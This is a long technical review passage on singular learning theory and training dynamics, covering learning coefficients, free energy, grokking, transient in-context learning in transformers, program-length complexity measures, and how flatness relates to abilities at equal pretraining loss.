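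In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extended the theory to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards. They trained an agent to find a piece of cheese on a grid. In about a third of episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. As training went on, the agent first moved up and left at random, then headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if possible, and finally went straight to the cheese. At each change, its regret (the gap between its reward and the best possible reward) fell sharply and the estimated learning coefficient rose. The pattern therefore isn't peculiar to autoencoders, but the prediction was qualitative and didn't include a calculated time for each change.

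The definition of the learning coefficient also causes a problem at training plateaus. *Math for AI safety* points out that these plateaus often lie near saddles, points from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. The volume that defines the coefficient doesn't shrink to zero around a saddle, because some nearby settings have a lower loss than the saddle. The paper proposes looking for a replacement in deep linear networks, where the plateaus can be worked out exactly. Chen and colleagues ran into a related difficulty. They got negative estimates at some solutions because the random walk had dropped into a solution with lower loss.

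### Do free energy differences predict waiting times?

In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (December 2025), Lakkapragada tested whether free energy could also predict how long a network takes to change solutions during training. The idea came from the Arrhenius law in chemistry, which relates the speed of a reaction to an energy. Lakkapragada hypothesized that the logarithm of the waiting time depends linearly on the difference between the network's free energy before and after the change.

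The first experiment used addition modulo 53, a common kind of task for studying grokking, or delayed generalization. Lakkapragada trained 500 networks, of which 168 grokked. Among those, the waiting time was related to the free energy difference in the direction Lakkapragada counts as support, but the linear fit was poor, with a low $R^2$ (the share of variation a fit explains). The analysis leaves out the 332 networks that didn't grok. Some of them may have needed more time, so the sample probably excludes the longest waits.

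The second experiment used 60 copies of the toy model of superposition, trained for 4,500 steps each. A drop in the smoothed loss counted as a change if it made up at least 10% of the run's total improvement. The fitted line sloped in the opposite direction to the one for modular addition. With a simpler way of detecting changes and no smoothing, the slope reversed again. Lakkapragada calls this result inconclusive, which seems right, since the direction of the slope depended on how changes were detected.

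The signs in the paper are also confusing, because its formula implies a rising line when the temperature is positive, but the paper treats a falling line as confirmation. Its free energies also omit the constant term, which moved the switch to the 6-gon by more than 150 examples.

A larger difficulty is that in the chemical law, reaction speed depends on the barrier, the energy that molecules need to get from one state to the other, rather than on the energy difference between the two states. Two reactions can therefore release the same energy and proceed at very different speeds. Similarly, the free energies of the 5-gon and the 6-gon determine which one Bayesian learning prefers, but contain no information about the barrier between them. Lakkapragada recognizes this and asks for a method of estimating the barriers.

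In one simple case, the barrier can be calculated. In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) studied a deep linear network with 170 parameters and a penalty on large weights. They started it in a solution that had learned only one of two features. It took about 5,500 passes through the data to learn the other, while a randomly initialized network learned both in about 10. The Arrhenius law predicts that the logarithm of the waiting time is linear in the batch size (the number of examples per training step) divided by the learning rate. When they varied the learning rate tenfold, a straight line fit the results with an $R^2$ of 0.991.

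Yet Ersoy and Wiesner could not have forecast those times from the loss alone. The lowest path out of the trap had a barrier of about 0.003, while the slope of the fitted line implied an effective barrier of 0.15, fifty times as high. They attribute the difference to the many other directions in which the network can move.

Researchers also dispute whether the same law holds for other networks. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) argues that the analogy fails for ordinary gradient training with squared error, because the noise in the training steps varies with the loss. According to theoretical work it cites, the rate of escape depends on the logarithm of the loss at the barrier and follows a power law in the learning rate rather than an exponential law.

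## Transformers that generalize first and memorize later

Chen and colleagues could calculate their autoencoder's change from one solution to another because they knew the competing solutions exactly. Carroll and colleagues looked for a similar change in transformers trained on a problem with two known solutions. Some of these transformers learned to handle new tasks, then lost that ability as training continued, even though the training loss kept falling. Such a temporary ability is hard to forecast with any method that assumes a lower loss means more ability.

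### One training problem with two solutions

The transformer is trained on linear regression. Each training sequence contains 16 examples, and each example pairs a list $x$ of eight random numbers with a single number $y$, which is a weighted sum of those eight numbers plus some noise. The eight weights stay the same throughout a sequence and together define the task. The transformer has to predict each $y$ from its $x$ and the earlier examples. It never receives the weights, so it has to infer them. Researchers call this in-context learning, because the network adapts to its input while its parameters stay fixed.

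Before training, the experimenters draw $M$ tasks at random from a bell curve. Each training sequence uses one of these tasks, but the sequences are always new, so a network can memorize the tasks but not the examples. Raventós and colleagues introduced this setup and identified two estimators that a trained transformer can end up imitating.

One is ridge regression, which estimates the task $t$ as

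$$\hat t = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

where $X$ holds the lists seen so far, $y$ the answers, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise (0.125 here). It makes no use of the $M$ training tasks, so it works equally well on new ones.

The other estimator knows only the $M$ training tasks. It checks how well each of them explains the examples so far, then averages the tasks with weights

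$$w_m \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - t_m \cdot x_j)^2\Big)$$

Suppose the squared errors add up to 0.5 for one task and 1.5 for another. The difference of 1, divided by $2\sigma^2 = 0.25$, is 4, so the first task gets $e^4 \approx 55$ times as much weight. If the true task isn't on the list, the estimator still returns a blend of the listed tasks, and that blend is usually wrong. This memorizing estimator is technically called the discrete minimum mean squared error estimator.

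On the training tasks, the memorizing estimator has a lower expected loss than ridge regression for every finite number of tasks $M$. Most of its advantage comes from the first few examples in a sequence, because estimating eight unknown weights from scratch takes about eight examples, while a few are usually enough to identify one task from a list of 64. The advantage shrinks as $M$ grows, and the two estimators become the same in the infinite limit.

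### An ability that lasts for part of a run

Carroll and colleagues trained 24 two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters each. The number of training tasks ranged from 1 to 32,768, and one network got a new task for every sequence. All the networks started from the same parameters and trained for 150,000 steps of 1,024 sequences each. The table shows when each network's error on new tasks was lowest and which estimator the finished network resembled.

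| Number of tasks $M$ | Step with lowest error on new tasks | Finished network |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 | memorizing |
| 32 | 3,180 | memorizing |
| 64 | 9,200 | memorizing |
| 128 | 14,700 | memorizing |
| 256 | 29,700 | in between |
| 512 | 34,400 | ridge |
| 1,024 | 145,300 | ridge |

When networks were trained on 16 to 128 tasks, their error on new tasks first fell toward that of ridge regression, then rose to match the memorizing estimator's. They did best on new tasks after 2% to 10% of their training. Networks trained on fewer tasks went more or less directly to memorizing, while those trained on 362 or more reached ridge regression's error and stayed there.

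The group also compared the networks' predictions on sequences from a task that all of them had trained on. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to plot each network's training as a path in two dimensions. As $M$ increased toward 128, the paths bent further toward ridge regression before turning to the memorizing estimator. But the two dimensions captured only 27.5% of the variation, and the method can produce bends from purely random motion, so the group relies on the bends only because they match the changes in error on new tasks.

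Transient abilities also occur in other small models. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) describes a classifier that first uses the labeled examples in its input, then gradually switches to memorized labels. According to *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025), training can replace the mechanism for using context with stored knowledge while the overall loss continues to fall.

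### Three regimes and the measured coefficients

If the memorizing estimator always has the lower loss, it isn't obvious why a network would learn ridge regression at all. Carroll and colleagues propose that ridge regression is simpler. To explain when the memorizing solution takes over, they use the crossing condition without its constants. As $M$ grows, they expect this solution's advantage in loss to shrink and its learning coefficient to rise, because there are more tasks to store. That gives three regimes:

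- With few tasks, the memorizing solution has both the lower loss and the lower learning coefficient, so training should go straight to it.
- With an intermediate number, it has the lower loss but the higher coefficient. Training should reach ridge regression first and leave it later, and the switch should come later as $M$ increases.
- With many tasks, its advantage in loss is tiny and its coefficient much higher. The switch then requires a very large $n$, so training should end before it happens.

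The transience was already known when the group wrote these down, so they explain it rather than forecast it. The assumptions about loss and complexity could still have been wrong, but the one about loss held, since the gap between the two estimators shrank as $M$ grew.

To test the assumption about complexity, the group estimated the learning coefficient of each finished network. They used the network trained on unlimited tasks as the reference for ridge regression, and the other networks trained on many tasks had nearly the same coefficient. Among the memorizing networks, the coefficient started below this reference and rose with $M$, crossing it at about the number of tasks where transience begins. This is the best evidence for the explanation, because the method did not force the crossing to happen there.

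Above $M = 32$, however, the coefficient of the memorizing networks stopped rising. The group suspects that these networks only partly imitate the memorizing estimator. The switch to memorization still came later as tasks were added, with the step of lowest error on new tasks moving from 3,180 at 32 tasks to 14,700 at 128. If the difference in complexity stayed about the same over that range, the shrinking gap in loss must account for nearly all of the delay.

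The estimates are also better for ranking networks than for calculating when a transition will happen, and the group did not try to calculate a critical sample size. The standard formula sets $n\beta$, which controls how far the random walk strays, to $n/\log n$. With 153.6 million training sequences, $n\beta$ would be about 8 million, but the group set it to 30 to keep the walk stable. Some walks had also not fully settled, particularly at the final checkpoints of networks trained on few tasks, which supply the values for the memorizing solution. The drift was below 2% at 22 of the 25 checkpoints the group examined.

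They also tracked the coefficient during training. For some of the smaller values of $M$ that showed transience, the coefficient rose sharply around the step where the error on new tasks was lowest. For larger values, the rise was weak or absent. A developer using the coefficient as an alarm would have had little or no warning that the ability was about to disappear.

### Why some networks never memorize

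The free energy formula implies that every network trained on a finite number of tasks should eventually move away from ridge regression, however small the resulting improvement in loss. But the networks trained on 362 or more tasks showed no sign of doing so.

Carroll and colleagues consider several reasons why the networks don't switch completely to memorizing, and don't settle on one. The networks may need more training, but with 256 and 362 tasks, the lowest error on new tasks came before step 30,000, which left 120,000 steps to complete the switch. The networks may also be too small to imitate the memorizing estimator well enough. Storing the tasks is unlikely to be the problem, since 362 tasks of eight weights are only 2,896 numbers, though the network also needs parameters to compare those tasks with the examples. In smaller networks, ridge regression persisted starting at a slightly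 lower number of tasks, so size seems to have some effect.

Another possibility is that networks become less able to change. All the networks' learning coefficients declined late in training. Hoogland and colleagues had seen many internal weights collapse toward zero during a similar decline, which could make further changes difficult. Finally, training may not follow the Bayesian formula.

The explanation of the third regime also depends on an untested assumption that the memorizing solution would be much more complex. None of the networks with 362 or more tasks learned that solution, so the group could not measure its coefficient. The plateau above 32 tasks does not support the assumption either.

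### Program length instead of the learning coefficient

In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) measure complexity without needing a trained network for each solution. The solutions they compare are ideal estimators defined by formulas, so they write each one as a computer program and measure how far they can compress it. They could not use the learning coefficient because it depends on a network's architecture.

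The compressed files contain the program's code, without comments, and any data it needs. The group runs four standard compression programs and takes the smallest result in bits as an upper limit on the Kolmogorov complexity. This is the length of the shortest program that does the job, and nobody can compute it in general. The memorizing estimator needs a list of all its tasks, so its file grows with $M$, while the generalizing estimator's file stays the same size. With 64 tasks of eight weights and 32 bits per weight, the list takes 16,384 bits and hardly compresses because the numbers are random.

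The group combines program length and loss in a formula for the log-odds $\eta$ of the memorizing solution over the generalizing one, after $N$ training steps:

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,(L_{\text{gen}} - L_{\text{mem}}) \;-\; \ln 2\,\big(K_{\text{mem}}^{\beta} - K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\big)$$

$L$ is an estimator's average loss on the training tasks, and $K$ is its program length. The loss term favors memorizing and grows with training. The complexity term stays fixed and favors generalizing, because the memorizing program is normally longer. When $\eta$ is zero, neither solution is favored.

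The three remaining parameters come from fitting the formula to trained networks:

- $\alpha$ describes how inefficiently the network learns from its data. A perfect Bayesian learner would correspond to $\alpha = 0$. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, a hundred times as many steps count as only ten times as much evidence.
- $\beta$ converts program length into a penalty for the transformer. With $\beta = 1$, a difference of 16,384 bits would mean prior odds of $2^{16384}$ to 1 against memorizing. With $\beta = 0.5$ and a very short generalizing program, the odds would be about $2^{128}$ to 1.
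- $\gamma$ sets the overall strength of the evidence from the loss.

When the group fixed $\beta$ at 1, the formula penalized complexity far too much, and without $\alpha$ it predicted memorization much too early.

This formula resembles the free energy formula, but its complexity penalty doesn't grow with the number of examples as $\lambda \log n$ does. The whole penalty is a preference that exists before training, so it corresponds to the constant $c$, which Carroll and colleagues leave out.

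Program length also ignores which calculations are easy for a transformer, so the fitted $\beta$ has to account for the architecture instead. In one set of experiments, $\beta$ fell exponentially as the networks got wider. Wurgaft and colleagues consider it a major limitation that the complexity measure leaves out the architecture, and they suggest replacing program length with a measure of effective parameters, such as the learning coefficient.

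### Fits, held-out results and forecasts

The group tested the formula on three problems. The first was linear regression. In the second, the transformer receives balls drawn from one of $M$ urns and predicts the next ball, either by recognizing the urn or by counting the balls so far. In the third, it receives noisy items with labels and has to label a noisy copy of one of them, either by memorizing the label of every item or by copying the label from its input.

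For each combination of problem, context length, task size and network width, they trained 11 networks on between 4 and 4,096 tasks, usually for 100,000 steps. This gave 72 maps, each showing how behavior varied with the number of tasks and the training step. They converted $\eta$ into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$, and used it to weight an average of the two estimators' predictions. They then compared this average with the transformer's output.

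The match was very close: averaged over the maps, $R^2$ was 0.97 for regression, agreement was 0.92 for classification, and rank correlation was 0.97 for the urns. The formula also reproduced each map's boundary between generalizing and memorizing, although the group had not fitted it to that boundary directly.

These figures mostly show that the formula fits well. For each map, the group fitted $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ on 80% of the combinations of task number and training step, and the formula also did well on the 20% held out. Because the held-out combinations came from the same grid, this test mainly shows that the formula can fill gaps between known results. It doesn't show whether someone could fit the formula early in a run and forecast the rest. Filling the gaps with three parameters is still impressive, since an earlier method needed a separate weight for every combination,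 or more than 900 for many of the maps.

The formula for the time of the switch comes closer to a forecast. Setting $\eta$ to zero and solving for $N$ gives

$$N^* = \left[\frac{\ln 2\,\big(K_{\text{mem}}^{\beta} - K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\big)}{\gamma\,(L_{\text{gen}} - L_{\text{mem}})}\right]^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

Suppose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5 and the generalizing program is short. Doubling the number of tasks raises the numerator by a factor of about 1.4. If the doubling also halves the gap in loss, the fraction grows by a factor of 2.8 and the switch comes eight times later. Wurgaft and colleagues predicted from this formula that the switch time would grow faster than linearly with the number of tasks.

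They checked this on the urns. With up to 128 tasks, 100,000 training steps were enough to see the switch. For 256 and 512 tasks, they trained for 2 million and 10 million steps and gradually lowered the learning rate. The switch time grew faster than linearly, as predicted. But the last two points, where the formula had to extrapolate furthest, departed from the predicted curve because the networks moved toward memorizing more slowly than expected.

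The times in Carroll and colleagues' table don't show the same trend. When the number of tasks rose eightfold, from 16 to 128, the step with the lowest error on new tasks rose less than sixfold. The two results need not conflict, because that step marks the start of the decline, while $N^*$ marks the point where the network is equally close to both estimators. The learning rate was also still rising during the first 50,000 steps, so later steps counted for more.

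The formula also failed in three classification maps with 16-dimensional items. When there were few tasks, the two programs had nearly the same length, and the formula didn't predict that the networks would memorize. The group multiplied the program length of the generalizing estimator by five in these maps only, which fixed most of the problem. With a constant learning rate, some networks also stopped partway to memorizing, although the formula predicts full memorization. Lowering the learning rate during training helped, but not reliably. In one regression experiment, it worked when the learning rate took 500 steps to reach its peak but not when it took 5,000.

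The formula also doesn't cover the beginning of training, when a network resembles neither estimator, so it can predict when the network loses the general ability but not when that ability first appears.

### A race, a capacity limit or unfinished learning

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, studied a related problem, in which each sequence comes from one of $M$ random processes. In each process, the next symbol depends only on the current one. Their two-layer transformers learned a general method based on counting pairs of symbols only if there were more than about 94 processes. With somewhat more than that, the method appeared and later gave way to memorization. The time in between grew roughly as

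$$\Delta\tau \propto (M^* - M)^{-2}, \qquad M^* \approx 7{,}000$$

Increasing the number of processes from 1,000 to 4,000 halves the distance to $M^*$, so the ability lasts about four times as long. The group expects that above $M^*$ the network will never memorize.

A limit on capacity would answer Carroll and colleagues' open question. To support this explanation, Gibson and colleagues built a reduced network with only the parts needed for memorizing. The number of processes at which memorizing stopped being worthwhile depended mostly on the part that turns a recognized process into predictions. Removing one layer from that part lowered the number by a factor of ten.

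Wurgaft and colleagues' formula instead gives a finite switch time whenever memorizing has any advantage in loss, though the time may be too long to observe. They point out that networks trained on many tasks slowly become more similar to the memorizing estimator even while they get better at generalizing. Training the networks for longer can't easily settle the dispute, because both accounts predict very long waits near the limit.

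The lower boundary, at 94 processes, is a bigger problem for explanations based on complexity. Gibson and colleagues argue that it depends on which mechanism forms faster. They slowed the learning of the general mechanism by reducing some of its updates, without changing how the network calculates its output, and the boundary moved up by about a factor of two. This intervention can't change the loss or learning coefficient of any solution, because both depend only on the network's output at given parameters. A forecast based on free energy would therefore not have predicted the shift.

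Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, argue that a network generalizes for a while because it has learned only the simpler part of the memorizing solution, not because two solutions compete. They analyzed kernel machines, simple learners whose features are fixed in advance, on the regression problem. Kernel machines learn a function piece by piece, starting with simple polynomials. One early piece multiplies each earlier answer by its inputs and adds up the results, which gives a rough estimate of the task and is approximately ridge regression. The memorizing estimator contains the same piece, along with more complicated ones that depend on the particular training tasks.

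Their experiment with transformers challenges program length in particular. They trained 12-layer networks on 256 tasks and changed only the statistical shape of the task set. With ordinary random tasks, the networks generalized and then memorized. When they removed the set's kurtosis, a measure of how its extreme values differ from those of a bell curve, the network kept generalizing throughout the run. With 30% of the kurtosis left, memorization came later than usual.

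A list of 256 tasks takes about the same number of bits in each case, and the memorizing estimators performed similarly. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula would therefore probably give similar switch times, unless the fitted parameters changed. The learning coefficient could do better if it is higher for the task set without kurtosis, since it depends on how the network carries out the calculation.

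*Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (2024) had earlier derived the number of tasks at which a simplified transformer moves from memorizing to generalizing. But Turnbull and Simon point out that such models can't represent the memorizing estimator, so they can't show a general ability that later disappears.

### What the simpler methods would forecast

A forecaster using a single loss threshold, like the one Du and colleagues propose, could predict when a network trained on 64 tasks gains the ability to handle new tasks, but would keep predicting that ability after the network had lost it. Adding a second threshold, below which the ability disappears, would describe the result, but someone would first have to train a network past that threshold to find it. The threshold would also change with the number of tasks, because the losses of both estimators do.

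Choosing the solution with the lowest loss doesn't work either, because it selects the memorizing estimator from the start for every finite number of tasks. For 16 to 128 tasks, this correctly predicts the final state but misses the earlier period of generalization. For 362 or more tasks, it predicts the wrong final state, at least within 150,000 steps.

A continuous metric can't remove the effect, because squared error is already continuous. Extrapolating squared error can also mislead. With 64 tasks, the error on new tasks is lowest at step 9,200 and then rises, but a curve fitted to the earlier improvement would give no reason to expect the rise.

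Without estimating complexity, a developer could detect the ability fading by regularly testing the model on new tasks, but only once the fading had started. To predict it in advance, the developer could measure the switch times with few tasks and extrapolate directly to more. Neither Carroll and colleagues nor Wurgaft and colleagues compared their account with such an extrapolation, so it is unclear how much the complexity term would improve the forecast.

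## Networks with equal training loss and different abilities

In the regression experiments, the training loss kept falling while the ability to handle new tasks appeared and then disappeared. In grokking, a network starts to get new examples right long after it has fitted its training set, while its training loss stays near zero, so neither extrapolating that loss nor setting a threshold on it can predict when the change will happen. The free energy formula might do better because it also includes the learning coefficient, which can differ between two solutions with the same loss.

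### Grokking in quadratic networks

Lakkapragada used modular addition to study waiting times. In this task, the network receives two whole numbers between 0 and $p-1$ and has to return the remainder when their sum is divided by $p$. It trains on some of the $p^2$ possible pairs and is tested on the rest.

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Phase Transition between Competing Basins*, derived exact learning coefficients for a small network on this task. The network has one hidden layer of $K$ units, each of which squares its input. In a typical experiment, $p$ is 53, $K$ is 1,024, and the network trains on 40% of the 2,809 pairs.

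For the memorizing solution, they assume that the first layer keeps its random starting weights and only the second layer learns. In the generalizing solution, both layers have adapted to the task, and $K_{\text{eff}}$ of the hidden units are active, meaning that they affect the output. The coefficients are

$$\lambda_{\text{mem}} = \tfrac12\, p\,\min(l, K), \qquad \lambda_{\text{gen}} = \tfrac12\, K_{\text{eff}}\,(3p-1)$$

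where $l$ is the number of independent patterns that random hidden units can produce. Both formulas are half of a parameter count. The memorizing count covers only the weights from the hidden units to the $p$ outputs. Here $l$ is larger than $K$, so the coefficient is ½ · 53 · 1,024 = 27,136. In the generalizing solution, each active unit has $2p$ incoming and $p$ outgoing weights, minus one because a change in the size of the incoming weights can cancel a change in the outgoing ones. That gives 79 per active unit.

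The generalizing solution is simpler only if at most 343 units are active. If all 1,024 are active, its coefficient is 80,896, about three times that of the memorizing solution. The comparison is also uneven, because only the generalizing count includes the first layer. The memorizing formula also assumes that the network gets every pair right, including pairs absent from its training data, while a real memorizing network fails on those. The exact results therefore don't prove that grokking leads from a complex solution to a simpler one.

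The measurements are better evidence for that. Cullen and colleagues estimated the coefficient throughout training, using only the training pairs. The estimate closely followed the validation loss and fell as the network began to generalize. They saw similar curves with other values of $p$, widths, and learning rates. Changing the settings of the random walk changed the estimates by orders of magnitude, so the absolute numbers mean little, but the group kept those settings fixed within each comparison.

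The fall coincided with generalization, so it gave no clear advance warning. A developer with held-out pairs could see the same change by testing the network on them. The coefficient would be more useful for an ability that nobody has a test for.

Wider networks also ended with proportionally higher coefficients, although networks of every width generalized. The group concludes that a wide network's solution isn't just the narrow network's solution plus some idle units. A forecaster therefore can't measure a solution's coefficient in a small network and reuse it for a larger one.

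### Language models with equal pretraining loss

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, studied whether language models with equal training loss can differ in ability. They generated artificial text from known rules or from an existing model, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss. They trained models to fill in a hidden word, and the models' loss came very close to that minimum. They usually tested a model by training a linear classifier on its internal representations and measuring the classifier's accuracy on a new task.

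They found three ways to change this accuracy with almost no change in pretraining loss: continuing to train after the loss had leveled off, using a larger model, and changing the training algorithm by adding an objective designed to harm performance on later tasks. They also tested a hypothetical model, a lookup table whose internal representation is the list of correct probabilities. The results table covers text generated by a random grammar, where the lowest possible loss is 3.196.

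| Model | Pretraining loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training with the harmful objective | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table has a perfect loss and the worst accuracy, so the small differences in loss can't explain the results.

Flatness did track accuracy. The group measured it by summing the curvature of the loss over all parameter directions. On a third task, the ordinary model had a total curvature of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, while the harmed model had 19.3 and 50.2%. Among models of different sizes, total curvature fell from 19.8 to 12.6 as accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%.

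Flatness in this sense differs from the learning coefficient $\lambda$. The losses $w^2$ and $100w^2$ both have a learning coefficient of ½, but the second has a hundred times the curvature. For a bowl-shaped minimum, the amount of curvature affects the free energy through the constant $c$, which most calculations leave out. These results suggest that the shape of the loss around a solution matters, but they don't show that $\lambda$ is the right way to measure it.

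Later work with natural text supports part of this. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) compared models trained with a standard method to models trained with a method that seeks flat regions. They fine-tuned both on new material and measured how much worse each became at predicting the original kind of text. Among 60-million-parameter models with equal pretraining loss, those trained toward flatness forgot less. The group also trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model on a final 50 billion tokens with each method. After fine-tuning on math problems, the flat version's scores on a set of general benchmarks fell 31% less than the standard version's.

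One reason to expect this is that, near a minimum, moving the parameters by $\Delta$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac12\Delta^\top H \Delta$, where the matrix $H$ describes the curvature. If fine-tuning moves two models equally far, the one with less curvature in the direction it moves forgets less. But this argument is about how well a model keeps its existing abilities, while Liu and colleagues measured how well it supports new ones.

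A model with higher pretraining loss can perform better after fine-tuning. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares versions of the same OLMo-2 model that differ only in weight decay, a training setting that shrinks the parameters. The version with the usual setting of 0.1 had a pretraining loss of 2.609, and those with 0.3 and 1.0 had losses of 2.621 and 2.706. After fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, the two versions with higher loss did noticeably better.

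In the most direct recent test, by contrast, flatness added no reliable information about quality among models with equal fine-tuning loss. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned models from two families on four commercial datasets and had an automated judge score the outputs. However, they measured flatness after fine-tuning and tested models on the task they had just learned, so flatness before fine-tuning could still affect what a model retains. In the same study, models fine-tuned with the Muon optimizer reached flatter solutions than those fine-tuned with the standard one. They performed about equally well on the task but kept more of their general ability to follow instructions.

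### How this fits with the loss thresholds

Du and colleagues found that models of different sizes scored nearly the same at equal pretraining loss. This seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, but much of the difference comes from what each group varied. Du's models shared a corpus, a tokenizer, nearly the same architecture and an ordinary training method. When the setup is fixed like this, training probably leads to similar solutions at a given loss. Liu's group changed the setup, in one case to try to separate loss from ability.

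O'Neill and colleagues also found that, in fine-tuning, lower loss went with higher judged quality when they held the model, dataset and recipe fixed, with rank correlations between −0.38 and −0.88. But loss did not correctly rank models from different families.

The recipe can't be the whole explanation, because Liu and colleagues also found that larger models did better at equal loss after ordinary training, and Du's group varied size too. Liu's models were near the lowest possible loss, where any further improvement has to appear in something other than the loss, while Du's models could still reduce their loss substantially. The effect of size in Liu's work was also smallest on the most realistic text, at 2.0 percentage points, which would be hard to see in a plot of benchmark scores. A classifier trained on a model's representations can also use information that the model doesn't use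 in its own answers.

A loss threshold is therefore most reliable for models trained with the same recipe as the models it was measured on. A developer who switches optimizers or raises the weight decay should check the threshold again, even if the training text and tokenizer stay the same.

### Choosing between two bracket-matching algorithms

If two solutions have equal loss, the free energy formula implies that making one more complex should make it less likely. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, tested whether this also holds in ordinary training.

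In one experiment, researchers trained small transformers to decide whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is correctly nested. The training set contained no strings with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order, such as "))((". A network could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by checking only whether the two kinds of parenthesis were equally frequent. Testing a network on the excluded strings shows which method it learned, because only a network that compares the counts accepts them.

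To find out which training examples affect which solution, Wang and Murfet took 30 existing networks, some of each kind, and 1,024 training strings. They estimated how each network's learning coefficient would change if a given string had more weight in the data. Two types of string stood out. Correctly nested strings with two extra closing parentheses at the end should make the nesting solution more complex, and strings with nearly equal counts should make the counting solution more complex.

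They built a new training set around each type by replacing some of the incorrect strings. Both algorithms still classified every example correctly. They then trained 100 networks on each of the three sets and tested them on the excluded strings.

| Training set | Average accuracy on excluded strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% |
| More strings that are almost nested | 0.4% |
| More strings with almost equal counts | 49.7% |

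Both changes worked in the intended direction. The first eliminated the nesting solution and, as planned, raised the estimated coefficients of the nesting networks while barely changing those of the counting networks. The second was supposed to make counting more complex, but it lowered the coefficients of all the networks, especially those that checked nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that this change to the data was too large for their method, which assumes small changes.

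This is stronger evidence than watching a coefficient during a run, because the researchers used the theory to choose an intervention and then saw its effect. But it doesn't show that Bayesian preference caused the effect. Adding examples also changes how quickly a network learns each algorithm, and the comparison didn't include a fourth training set with the same number of extra strings chosen by another rule.

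The formula also doesn't predict the proportion of networks that learn each algorithm, though it can suggest which way to shift it. If the losses are equal and the constants are ignored, the odds in favor of the simpler solution are $n^{|\Delta\lambda|}$. With 200,000 training examples, a difference of 1 in the learning coefficient gives odds of 200,000 to 1, so nearly every network should learn the same algorithm. But the original training set produced networks of both kinds.

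Another experiment changed how much weight a small language model's training loss gave to tokens that the model could predict by copying from earlier in the text. When these tokens counted two or four times as much, the copying mechanism formed earlier, and when they counted for nothing, it hardly formed at all. This shows that data can change when an ability appears, but the solutions did not have equal loss here, because the reweighting directly changed how much copying reduced the loss.

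### When the complex solution comes first

Grokking is a problem for anyone who wants to use complexity to predict the order of events. Let $a$ be the memorizing solution and $b$ the generalizing one. Their training losses are about equal, so the crossing condition for their free energies reduces to

$$\Delta\lambda \log n + \Delta c = 0$$

If $b$ has the lower coefficient, as the measurements suggest, and the constants are equal, the formula favors $b$ at every sample size above 1. The network memorizes first and may stay at that solution for most of the run, but a forecaster using this formula would expect it to generalize from the start. Complexity then predicts which solution the network ends up with, but not the order of the two solutions or the length of the delay.

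This also counts against Chen and colleagues' Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which requires the two free energies to cross at some sample size. In grokking, the coefficient falls while the training loss stays the same, so the free energies don't cross if the constants are left out.

One reply is that the constants are not equal. If the generalizing solution has much less weight before any data, $\Delta c$ is positive, and the preference switches at

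$$n^* = e^{\Delta c/|\Delta\lambda|}$$

With $\Delta c = 10$ and $|\Delta\lambda| = 2$, for example, memorizing is preferred up to about 148 examples. A smaller correction grows with $\log\log n$, which is only 1.9 at 1,000 examples, compared with 6.9 for $\log n$. More fundamentally, $n$ may be too small here for the formula to apply, since the network with 1,024 hidden units has 162,816 parameters and only about 1,120 training pairs.

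The constants could restore the right order as the amount of data grows, but they can't explain the delay, because the network trains on the same pairs throughout the run. A developer could use a critical sample size to estimate how many pairs the network needs before generalizing becomes the preferred solution, and could test the estimate by training on different shares of the pairs. But the developer couldn't use it to predict how many passes through the data the change will take. This was less of a problem for Carroll and colleagues, because their transformers received new sequences at every step, so the number of examples increased with training time.

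The other reply is that the order comes from training dynamics. Cullen and colleagues draw on a theory by Tian in which the second layer can quickly fit the training set using the first layer's random features. The first layer changes very little until it receives a signal that reflects the task's structure. The network memorizes first because that solution is quicker to reach, even if a simpler one exists.

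Something must then push training away from a solution that already fits the data. Weight decay can do this, because it penalizes large parameters even when the loss is zero. Cullen and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which limiting the size of the weights could suppress or induce grokking. The size of the weights also takes much less compute to measure than the learning coefficient, so a forecaster should probably try it first.

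Their own experiments also show that the delay depends on the learning rate. They averaged the gap between training and validation accuracy over each run that ended in generalization, and this average fell steeply as the learning rate increased. The learning rate doesn't appear in the free energy formula and doesn't change the loss or coefficient of any solution. The group suggests that larger steps steer the network away from complex solutions, and the highest coefficient during a run was lower at higher learning rates. But larger steps would shorten the delay even if the network followed the same path.

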